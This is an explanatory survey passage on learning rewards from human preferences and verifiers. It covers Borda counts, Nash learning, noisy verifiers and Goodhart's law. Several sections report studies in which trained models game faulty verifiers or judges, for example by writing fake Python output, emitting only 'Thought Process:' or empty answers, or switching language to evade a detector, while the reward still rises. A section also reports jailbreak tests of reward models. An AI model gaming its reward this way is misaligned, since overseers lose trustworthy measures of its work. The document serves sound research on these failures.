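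Siththaranjan and colleagues call the users' income hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The time of day was hidden context for the robot vacuum cleaner's designer. In that example, the owner gave numerical scores, so the reward model learned their average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons instead ranks responses by their Borda count, if the developer compares all pairs equally often. A response's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others.

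This follows from how the model fits its scores. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over all its rivals, must equal its actual average win rate, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. A response with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate against every rival, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that this result requires a reward model that can give any response any score, which real networks only approximate.

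The Borda count can rank another option above the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other one head to head. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each other colour by three votes to two, and there is no cycle, so a scalar could rank blue first. But red wins seven comparisons (two against blue and five against green), while blue wins six and green two, and red's fitted score is about 0.3 higher than blue's.

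Red wins only because green is included. Without green, blue would win by three votes to two. The top response can therefore depend on which weaker responses the developer included. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists related problems that reward models may inherit from the Borda count, such as the winner changing when someone adds near-copies of an option. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, any method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking will sometimes rank two options differently because of a third, unless it fails to respect unanimous preferences or simply follows one person.

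Evaluators who understand the rule can also exploit it. If two of blue's three supporters falsely rank red last, red's total falls from seven to five and blue wins. One remedy, called random dictatorship, is to pick an evaluator at random and follow that person's ranking, so nobody gains by lying. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as its main example of a method that resists manipulation.

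### What can comparisons reveal?

The Borda result assumes that every pair is compared equally often. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the general case. With enough data, training finds the Bradley-Terry model that comes closest to people's actual choices, weighting each pair by how often it appears. If the developer never compares red with green, for instance, blue gets the top score.

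Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. With 131,072 comparisons, the model's predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley-Terry assumption held and 6.6 when it did not. The scores converged to their targets about equally well in both cases. More labels had made the scores more precise, but when the assumption failed, even the best available scores described the choices badly.

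Even perfect knowledge of everyone's choices would not reveal which response has the higher average utility. Suppose the minority in the earlier example valued B at 1 instead of 5. Everyone would make the same choices, but A would have the higher average, at 0.6 to 0.4. No method that uses only the choices can be right in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this limit applies to any preference learning algorithm that outputs a single definite ranking. They also found that the Bradley-Terry model does rank responses by average utility when people's disagreements behave like random noise that is independent and equally spread for every response. The Pell Grant does not meet this condition, because it matters enormously to some students and hardly at all to others.

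Averaging utilities is also a value choice. It puts one person's 5 and another's 1 on the same scale, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not provide a shared scale, since each person's zero and unit are arbitrary. A designer might reasonably judge that college funding matters more than a moment's irritation, but cannot get that judgement from the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

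### Predicting a range of scores

Their own remedy, distributional preference learning, replaces each response's score with a range of possible scores. One version learns an average μ and a spread σ for each response. It predicts people's choices by imagining one score drawn at random from each range:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ([μ(A) − μ(B)] / √[σ(A)² + σ(B)²])

As before, Φ turns a gap measured in standard deviations into a probability. Training adjusts the averages and spreads to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Another version learns a probability for each of several fixed score levels. In both versions, a wide spread is meant to indicate that hidden context affects how people judge a response, so the spread may not shrink with more data.

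Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a public dataset in which half the labels identify the more helpful of two responses and the other half identify the less harmful one. The reward model had no information about which question each evaluator had answered. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels alone, 77% for the harmlessness labels alone, and 53% for the two together. The method had detected the conflict, as the lower share for the combined labels shows.

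They then used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one. For the last row of the table, they judged each response by the score that had only 1 per cent of the response's range below it.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
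| Single score, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, all labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged near the bottom | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range did not help by itself; the improvement came from using the range cautiously. The experiment compared scores for ready-made responses without training a chatbot, so it does not show how well the method would work under optimisation.

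The ranges are also less informative than they look. The 60 to 40 split between A and B only implies that the gap in averages is about a quarter of the combined spread, so a gap of 0.25 with a spread of 1 fits the data as well as a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10. The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although the people who love B may be the ones who dislike A. Comparisons with other responses can narrow down the spreads, but they can't show how strongly each group feels.

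Someone must still choose how to turn a range into a decision. Using the bottom of the range gives small groups who object a near-veto, which makes sense when the request is for instructions on building a weapon. On a political question, it could favour a bland answer that few people object to or find useful.

### Replacing the score with a game

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, replaces the scalar score for each response with a network that takes two responses together and predicts the share of people who would prefer the first. Because the network does not score each response separately, it can represent a cycle. The paper gives an example in which three people, each with consistent preferences, produce the same two-thirds majorities as the evaluators above.

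Training becomes a game between two policies. Each produces a response, and each tries to have its own preferred. The goal is a policy π that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent π′:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

With the three rotated rankings, a policy that always answers A loses two thirds of the time to one that always answers C. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. When both players use this policy, they are at the Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, as when two people play rock, paper, scissors at random.

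When the majorities differ in size, the equilibrium can look strange. The same rule applied to the Oakland votes would choose Hutchinson 62 per cent of the time, Manigo 33 per cent and Resnick 5 per cent. Resnick is chosen least often even though he has the largest margin of victory. Manigo is useful in the mixture because only she beats Hutchinson, and Hutchinson is useful because he beats Resnick.

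If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy always chooses it. In the colour example, the policy would answer blue whether or not green was available. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that adding exact copies of a response does not affect this kind of solution either, so a developer could not change the result that way.

Liu and colleagues see the mixtures as a way to preserve minority preferences, and show that one appears exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. But a response that beats every rival by 51 to 49 is a Condorcet winner, so the policy would always give it and never the responses the 49 per cent preferred. Their argument that mixtures will be common relies on the same small panels as their argument about cycles. In practice, developers also penalise the policy for moving too far from an earlier version of the model, which can preserve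 some variety whichever method they use.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes population-proportional alignment, which aims to make the policy's answers reflect each preference in proportion to the share of people who hold it. The next table compares the idealised results of these approaches, without that penalty.

| Approach | 60% prefer A, 40% prefer B | Five people choosing a colour | Three rotated rankings | What decides the result |
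|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry score | A | Red | Three-way tie | Average win rate against the options compared |
| Average utility | B | Depends on the utilities | Depends on the utilities | Strength of feeling on a shared scale |
| Nash learning | A | Blue | Each a third of the time | Majorities, however weak the feeling |
| Proportional answers | A 60%, B 40% | Blue 60%, red 40% | Each a third of the time | The size of each group |

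All four approaches also depend on whose preferences count. Suppose 80 per cent of the college chatbot's users are well off. If the company counted each low-income student's choice five times, the Pell Grant would win the vote, but the comparisons can't show whether that weighting is fairer than counting everyone once. The company could often avoid the vote by having the chatbot ask about each student's family income and answer accordingly. A hospital robot in a shared corridor can't adapt to each person this way, because it has to move at one speed for everyone.

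## How much error in the reward can training tolerate?

Researchers can study errors in the reward with arithmetic, mathematics and programming problems, because whether an answer is right doesn't depend on opinion. If a verifier marks an answer wrongly, the fault is in the measurement, not the goal. Researchers add errors on purpose, train a model on the faulty reward, and then use a correct verifier to measure how much the model learned.

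Verifiers also make many errors even when researchers add none. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of them. A checker that compares text may reject 0.5 because the answer key has 1/2. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of correct answers rewritten in an equivalent form. Software tests tend to make the opposite error, passing programs that work only on the tested inputs. Some language models used as judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon.

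A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative denies a right answer its reward.

### Why random errors mostly weaken the signal

Suppose a verifier passes 20 per cent of wrong answers and fails 10 per cent of right ones. On average, a wrong answer earns 0.2 and a right answer earns 0.9, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7. In general, write r* for the correct reward (1 or 0), ρ⁺ for the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ for the false-negative rate. A wrong answer earns ρ⁺ on average and a right one earns 1 − ρ⁻, which a single formula can express:

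expected reward = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)r*

The formula assumes that errors are random and that their probability depends only on whether the answer is right. In this example, a policy that answers correctly with probability *a* then earns an average reward of 0.2 + 0.7*a*. This average rises with *a*, so the faulty reward still ranks policies in order of accuracy.

Statisticians call the gap, 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, Youden's index, or J. Its sign determines the direction of learning:

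| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Wrong answer earns | Right answer earns | J | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Normal learning |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Slower learning |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Much slower learning |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | No learning |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | The model gets worse |

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out the speed of learning for a common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several answers to each question and calculates an advantage for each one, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If p is the share of wrong answers, it changes over time at this rate:

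dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η sets the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can change the sign. When half the answers are wrong, σ is about 0.5 with or without the errors in the example, so a J of 0.7 makes learning about 70 per cent as fast as with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", because a positive J affects how long the model takes to learn but not where it ends up. They trained a small language model to write Python programs, using various rates of error in the reward, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

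The delay can still be long. Late in training, after time t, p falls in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect verifier, but only in proportion to 1/t if the verifier rejects some right answers. Cutting the remaining mistakes to a hundredth then takes about 100 times as long, compared with 10 times as long with a perfect verifier. A developer with a fixed budget may stop well before the two models reach the same accuracy. If the model never produces a right answer to a question, even a perfect verifier has no right answer to reinforce.

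A developer who knows the error rates can reverse the shrinkage. In the example, subtracting 0.2 from each reward and dividing by 0.7 turns a reward of 1 into 1.14 and a reward of 0 into −0.29. Right answers then earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0. But the correction also magnifies the random variation, and GRPO cancels the correction unless the developer applies it after GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

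### How much random error have models survived?

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems. For a random share of the questions, they flipped the rewards of all the model's answers, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right ones 0. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, began at about 5 per cent. It peaked at 75.9 per cent without flips and at 72.0 per cent when rewards were flipped for 40 per cent of the questions. Training failed at 50 per cent, where J is zero.

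Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance in programming. Their main model, Qwen3 8B, earned an average test score of 0.487 before training and 0.890 after training with correct rewards. Flipping the rewards for 20 per cent of the groups of answers lowered the final score by less than 1 percentage point, and flipping 30 per cent lowered it by about 2, but flipping 40 per cent lowered it substantially. These estimates are rough, and the confidence interval at 20 per cent includes a loss of up to 2.9 points.

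A flip of the whole group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is:

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

This has the right sign as long as p is below one half. Flipping the rewards of individual answers seemed to do more harm than flipping those of whole groups. At a rate of 10 per cent, the model's best score was 0.864 with individual flips and 0.891 with group flips, though the lower figure comes from only two runs. A likely reason is that a trained model often gets every answer in a group right. Flipping the whole group then leaves all the rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from that group, but flipping one reward penalises a right answer. Lv and colleagues had expected individual flips to matter less.

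Other models have tolerated far less error. When Lv and colleagues repeated their experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy fell to zero with 30 per cent of questions flipped. J was still 0.4, so according to the theory, learning should only have slowed. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Training in that study penalised the model for moving away from the original model. Random errors shrink the reward gap but not this penalty, so the model can settle closer to the original, however long training lasts. Part of the drop may also have occurred because the size of each update was not limited.

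The 72.0 per cent result is also weaker evidence than it seems. Lv and colleagues trained the same model with a reward for phrases such as "First I need to", without checking any answers. The model peaked at 70.2 per cent, before its reasoning became so long that it ran out of space to answer. Most of the rise from 5 per cent therefore required no information about which answers were right.

Gupta and Joshi describe an even stranger result, in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of MATH-500, compared with 3.8 per cent for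 a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) avoids this problem by using newly generated calculations. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards produced small and unstable gains at best, and inverted rewards quickly made it worse. These results are close to what the theory predicts for a J of 1, 0 and −1.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Systematic errors depend on something in the situation or in the answer. If they depend on the answer, a model can learn to trigger them or avoid them, and the noise formula no longer applies. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps per run, inserting a different error into the verifier in each run, then tested the models on 500 new sums.

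| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Fails a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Fails right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
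| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Before training, the models scored 20.6 and 16.2 per cent. In a delay, a model learns more slowly but eventually gets close to the normal result. A delay can still leave a large gap when training ends. OLMo3-7B finished 13.5 points below its normal result when the verifier marked half of the model's right answers wrong. In a plateau, accuracy stops rising too early, and in a collapse it falls.

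The models plateaued because almost all their answers came to earn the same reward, which left little to learn from. When the verifier passed answers that were nearly right, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100 per cent within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer then earned a reward of 1, so nearly every advantage was zero. The "Certainly" models likewise learned to begin with that word and do mostly correct arithmetic, after which they had little incentive to improve.

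When the rewarded word was "python", the models instead learned to write something that looked like a Python program, followed by made-up output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one response gave −33.0534. A policy that always writes "python" and gets every sum wrong earns the same reward as one that gets every sum right, but it is much easier to learn.

### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words with a measure they call conditional advantage:

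C(t) = the average correct advantage of the answers that contain trigger t

The correct advantage is what a perfect verifier would give. Suppose a model gives four answers to a sum and two are right. The right answers have a correct advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The word "Certainly" has a conditional advantage of +1 if it appears only in the two right answers, 0 if it appears in one right and one wrong answer, and −1 if it appears only in the two wrong answers.

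To test whether this measure predicts the outcome, they trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a verifier that passed any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. These four phrases illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of answers before training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
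| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning, and accuracy reached a plateau. A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage could cause a collapse, as with "reason step by", where the model repeated its instructions instead of answering. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage, such as "let me verify", tended to disappear before they could do harm, because training mostly reinforced correct answers that did not contain them.

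### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

Unlike the rate of a random error, the rate of a systematic error changes during training as the model's behaviour changes. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case, a verifier that failed every answer in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, but this only delayed training. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector.

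Reducing the verifier's initial error rate can even lower the model's final accuracy. In another experiment, the verifier accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but final accuracy was lower than when it accepted near misses on both sides, especially for OLMo3-7B. Accepting near misses on only one side appears to push the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

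The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" worked only 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50 per cent, the models did not exploit the trigger. A right answer then always earned a reward of 1, while a wrong answer containing "python" earned 0.5 on average.

The same verifier can also ruin training for one model without harming another. An instruction-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters never wrote "python" during training, so it never encountered the verifier's error, and it learned normally. Larger size alone did not prevent the damage, since a version of OLMo3 with 32 billion parameters showed the same delays, plateaus and collapse as the smaller one.

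Using a correct verifier on every tenth step made the plateaus temporary, but preventing the collapse required using one on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. A developer who watched only the faulty reward would see a near-perfect score with or without the collapse.

The researchers chose simple errors for these experiments, but models have learned to exploit similar ones in real judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to approve responses that began with a typical opening for reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94 per cent of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty responses, which the judge accepted.

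Plesner and colleagues also replaced their software tests with language model judges that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. The team ran each version only once, and the two judges differed in the kinds of errors they made as well as how often they made them.

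### Is noisy data harmless or destructive?

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reject the idea that models tolerate errors well. Earlier researchers had used Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own mistakes to build a dataset of answer keys meant to be wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16 per cent of the keys were right. They removed these and trained the model on the rest. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct keys, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Training with random numbers as keys made the model worse than it was before training.

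Unlike random flips, wrong keys of this kind cause the same error every time. Suppose the right answer to a question is 15, but the key is 12, which is also the model's usual answer. The verifier always rewards 12 and rejects 15, so the false-negative rate for this question is 1 and J is negative, even if the other keys are correct and J is positive on average. Zhu and Kang found that the model earned 149 per cent more reward with the wrong keys than with the correct ones, because it already tended to give the answers that the wrong keys rewarded.

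The disagreement is also partly about what counts as a large loss. With 10 per cent of the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang's model lost only 1.5 points. With half of them wrong, every algorithm they tried finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct keys. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points when the rewards for 40 per cent of questions were flipped. They compared this loss with a rise of 67 points and called the model robust, whereas Zhu and Kang compared their losses with the results of training on correct data.

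Real mistakes in the data can also lower accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and found errors in 372. Training on the corrected versions raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models. A correction method designed for random errors did not reliably recover the lost accuracy. It also failed on the mathematics problems, even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates.

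Gupta and Joshi draw a similar conclusion from the literature, that the structure of errors matters more than their frequency. The evidence comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

### When the tests leak

Not every systematic error leads to a plateau or a collapse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the errors already present in MBPP, a popular set of Python exercises with about three tests per task. Another project had written about 105 extra tests per task, which catch many wrong programs that the original tests pass. Zhang trained one group of models with the original tests as the reward and another with the extra tests, keeping everything else the same. Zhang registered the main comparison in advance, specifying that a loss of up to 1.5 points would be acceptable.

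On new tasks, the models trained with the leaky tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the other group, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points on the difference. Their training reward was 8.37 points higher than the other group's. About half of the programs that passed only the original tests were wrong. Most of the rest failed the extra tests for other reasons, such as faults in the tests.

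Each leak applied to particular wrong programs on a particular task, so the leaks gave the models no general trick to learn, unlike the word "python", which worked on every sum. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes. Zhang could largely predict which tasks would leak by sampling 16 programs per task before training and running both sets of tests on them.

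These results are only partly reassuring. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, and a larger model or a longer run might find leaks that these models missed. Even with the better tests, the main model gained only 2 to 3 points on new MBPP tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a substantial part of that gain.

### What carries over to human judgements?

The noise formula suggests that if people occasionally press the wrong button when comparing two responses, these mistakes will mostly slow training down. Lv and colleagues found some tolerance for error on open-ended questions. They trained reward models that agreed with human labels 85, 75 or 65 per cent of the time, then used each one to train a chatbot. The first two chatbots were almost equally good, with a net advantage of 4 per cent for the first, but the third was clearly worse. This may be partly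 because the least accurate reward model gave most responses similar scores.

Accuracy in that experiment meant agreement with people, so any mistake that people shared counted as correct. A researcher can measure the error rates ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ on arithmetic problems by comparing the verifier's verdicts with the right answers, but can only check verdicts on the clarity of an explanation against more opinions.

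Researchers can estimate people's error rate from how often they disagree only if they make mistakes independently. Two people who each independently choose the worse response 10 per cent of the time will disagree on 18 per cent of pairs, so a researcher could work backwards from 18 per cent to 10. But if both always choose the longer response, they will never disagree, and the same calculation will put their error rate at zero. Language-model judges have this problem too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent judges.

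Many of the human errors described earlier are systematic. People may overlook a subtle mistake in a fluent answer, or favour whichever response appears first. A chatbot can learn to exploit the first error by writing fluently, but not the second, because it doesn't control the order of the responses. Developers therefore need to know which features raise people's ratings without improving the answer, and how easily the model can produce them. Experts who carefully check a sample of responses could serve as the occasional correct verifier, though they may share some of the same biases.

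Treating people's consensus as the correct answer carries a similar risk to letting a model grade its own answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that earned a reward whenever its answer matched the one it gave most often. Within about 260 steps, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent, while the average reward kept rising. Researchers could detect the decline because the problems had known answers.

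An accurate judge is not enough if its instructions describe the wrong goal. In a study of medical questions that Gupta and Joshi cite, models earned rewards for meeting a list of written criteria. With a weak judge, a growing share of the newly credited criteria were ones the model had not met. This trend did not appear with a strong judge, but when other judges compared the responses without the list, they preferred the original model's responses on 78.4 per cent of prompts. For a choice like that of Sartre's student, there may be no correct ranking, so ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ would have no meaning.

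## Why does stronger optimisation make errors worse?

A reward can be right on average and still mislead an agent that uses it to pick the best option. Suppose a chatbot writes several responses to a prompt, all with a true value of 0, and a reward model scores each one. The reward model's errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest score will be about 1.5 for 10 responses, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000, even though the true value of the top-scoring response is always 0.

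### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. If someone picks a response before seeing any scores, its average error is zero. But the highest-scoring response wins partly because of its error, so that error tends to be positive. For any set of unbiased scores:

average score of the winner ≥ highest true value ≥ average true value of the winner

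The first step holds because the winning score is at least as high as the best response's score, which on average equals that response's true value. The second holds because no response is worth more than the best one.

The curse weakens when the options clearly differ. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected table for a choice between three options, the winner's score is 0.85 too high on average when the options are equally good. If their true values are 1 apart, the excess is 0.54 and the best option wins 73 per cent of the time. If they are 3 apart, the excess is 0.07 and the best option wins 98 per cent of the time.

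Errors that vary randomly each time average out, so they mostly just slow training down. But a reward model makes the same error every time it scores the same response, so an agent that finds an overrated response can collect the extra reward repeatedly.

Selection still helps if some responses are better than others. Suppose the true values are also normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and are independent of the errors.

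| Number of responses | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Half of the winning score is real, because the true values and the errors vary by the same amount. For independent normal values and errors that both average zero, the general rule is:

expected true value = score × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

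Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction of this kind, which discounts each score according to how unreliable it is. If all scores are equally unreliable, the same response still wins and only its estimated value changes. If some scores are less reliable than others, a different response can win. With the same distribution of true values as before, a response that scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 2 has an expected value of 0.6, while one that scores 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5 has an expected value of 1.6. An agent that receives only the scores will choose the first response, even though its expected value is lower.

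### When selection stops finding better options

In the table, more selection widens the gap between the winner's score and its true value, but the true value keeps rising. Whether it does depends on how the errors are distributed. Some quantities, such as financial returns, have heavy tails, which means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose a reward model gives a response a score of 10. If true values and errors are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most likely explanation is a true value of 5 and an error of 5. If the errors are heavy-tailed instead, the most likely explanation is an ordinary response with a very large error. For example, the reward model might overrate one response in 100,000 by 10 points or more, while only about one in 10²³ would have a true value of 10 or more.

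Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what happens when an agent picks at random from the options that score above a threshold, and the threshold keeps rising. The average true value returns to the average for all options if:

- the errors are independent of the true values
- the errors are subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed
- the true values have a finite average and a much thinner tail than the errors

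They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The agent ends up doing only as well as a random choice, which is less severe than the name suggests. The average true value instead rises without limit as optimisation gets stronger if the errors are independent and their tail is thinner than any exponential, and the true values have a finite average but no upper limit.

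Independence matters as much as the tails. Kwa and colleagues imagine a reward model that scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on mediocre ones, with true values between −1 and 1. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet a response that scores 6 is far more likely to be mediocre and overrated than truly excellent. As the threshold rises, the average true value settles at 1. (Kwa and colleagues put it at 0, but responses at the top of the mediocre range need the smallest errors to pass, so they come to dominate.)

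### When the true value falls

For optimisation to do actual harm, raising the reward has to use up something valuable. Suppose the hospital robot starts by spending a third of its time carrying parcels, a third greeting visitors and a third standing idle. The hospital values carrying at 1 and the other two activities at 0. The proxy reward, the one used in training, gives 1 for carrying but mistakenly gives 1.5 for greeting. If training always changes the robot's behaviour in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, the results are:

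| Stage of training | Carrying | Greeting | Idle | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| No idle time left | 40% | 60% | 0% | 1.30 | 0.40 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.50 | 0 |

At first the robot can do more of both activities by giving up idle time. Once that runs out, it can raise the proxy only by spending less time carrying parcels. If the proxy had given 0.9 for greeting, the robot would have carried parcels 53 per cent of the time when the idle time ran out, and 100 per cent at the end. That proxy would still be wrong, but it would lead to the best policy.

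*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains how optimising a proxy reward more strongly can lower the true reward in any environment with a finite number of states and actions. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and every reward corresponds to a direction in it. Training moves the policy's visit counts in the proxy's direction until they reach a face, then along that face. The true reward rises at first if the angle between its direction and the proxy's is less than 90 degrees. But the path changes direction at each new face, and the true reward may then start to fall. In simulations with randomly drawn rewards, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases.

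The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. The designer needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when the gain in proxy reward, per unit of change in the visit counts, drops below sin θ times its largest possible value. Until then, every reward within the angle θ of the proxy is still rising. If this gain per unit also shrinks with every step, no other stopping point on the training path gives a better guaranteed result.

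In the robot example, the angle is about 79 degrees, so training should stop when the slope drops below 98 per cent of its maximum. The slope drops to 33 per cent when the idle time runs out, so the rule stops training at the best point on the path. With greeting at 0.9, the angle is about 55 degrees and the rule stops training at the same stage, when the robot carries parcels only 53 per cent of the time. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but using it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee doesn't hold if the designer underestimates the angle.

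### Can an imperfect reward be safe to optimise?

A designer might hope to find a simplified reward that is safe however far training goes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ improves the first reward and worsens the second. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, provided the robot either definitely cleans or definitely skips each room.

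That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic 60 per cent of the time and cleans nothing else scores 0.6 on both rewards. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time, scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues studied finite environments with Markov rewards. They proved that for an agent that can use any random policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them treats all policies as equal. The result still holds if the agent considers only policies that come close to the highest proxy reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. But if the agent chooses from a finite list, and at least two policies on it have different visit counts, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without treating them all as equal.

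The proof is simplest for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best or the worst policy. As the chance of following the best policy goes from 0 to 1, both rewards rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum. Any other policy must therefore match one of these mixtures on the first reward and one on the second. If those two mixtures were different, a mixture between them would beat the policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, which would make the rewards hackable. The two mixtures must therefore be the same, so both rewards must rank the policies in the same order.

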